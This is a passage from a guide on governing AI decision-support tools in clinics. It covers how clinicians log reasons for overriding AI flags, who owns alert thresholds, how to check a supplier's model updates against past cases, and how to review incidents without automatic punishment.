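Clinicians could choose the reason for overriding a flag from a short list: the patient declined, the clinic lacks the test or medicine, the clinician had already done it, or the flag was wrong. After coaching, about one visit in five at Penda ended with an unresolved red flag. At that rate, a clinician with 23 patients a day would give four or five reasons, which would take less than a minute at ten seconds each. Some staff will pick the first option just to close the pop-up, so a supervisor should discuss a few overrides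 with them every month.

The reasons also show who needs to act. If "no test available" appears every day, the manager has a supply problem that more training for the clinician will not solve. If "flag was wrong" keeps appearing, the tool's threshold or instructions may need changing.

One named clinician, at the district or the clinic's parent company, should be responsible for the thresholds. This person should approve each change and record its purpose, the evidence for it and the cases it is likely to miss. When a case is missed, reviewers should ask whether the choice of threshold was reasonable at the time and whether the clinician checked its effects afterwards. A missed case does not prove that the clinician chose badly, because every threshold misses some patients.

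Suppliers should give notice before they change a model or its instructions, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails. The threshold owner can run a fixed set of past cases through both versions and compare the results. With 200 cases, a fault that affects one case in 100 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only an 18% chance. Staff therefore also need an easy way to report strange advice after the change.

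### Reviewing an incident without automatic punishment

Staff who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes, just as the Indian team scolded over its dengue figures had a reason to under-report. A clinic that disciplines staff for every logged override will probably get fewer overrides and less truthful reasons for them.

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health workers for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* and recommend that institutions set rules for how staff document, challenge and override AI advice. Such rules let a reviewer compare a clinician's actions with what the clinic had asked for, rather than with what seems obvious after the harm.

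A clinic with one nurse cannot investigate itself, so the district should lead the review, with a clinician from elsewhere and someone who understands the software. The reviewers should save the records at once, because a supplier may delete or overwrite them. They should speak to the family as well as the staff, and tell the family what happened, including what the AI advised. They should also look at near misses, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught, since these reveal the same faults before anyone is hurt.

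"Without automatic punishment" still allows for discipline. A clinician who falsifies a note, or keeps ignoring danger signs despite coaching and enough time, should face a separate disciplinary process. So should a manager who repeatedly leaves urgent flags without a reader. After the man's stroke, retraining the nurse would achieve nothing. The district should name a deputy, require the supplier to forward unread flags, and test the arrangement the next time she is away.
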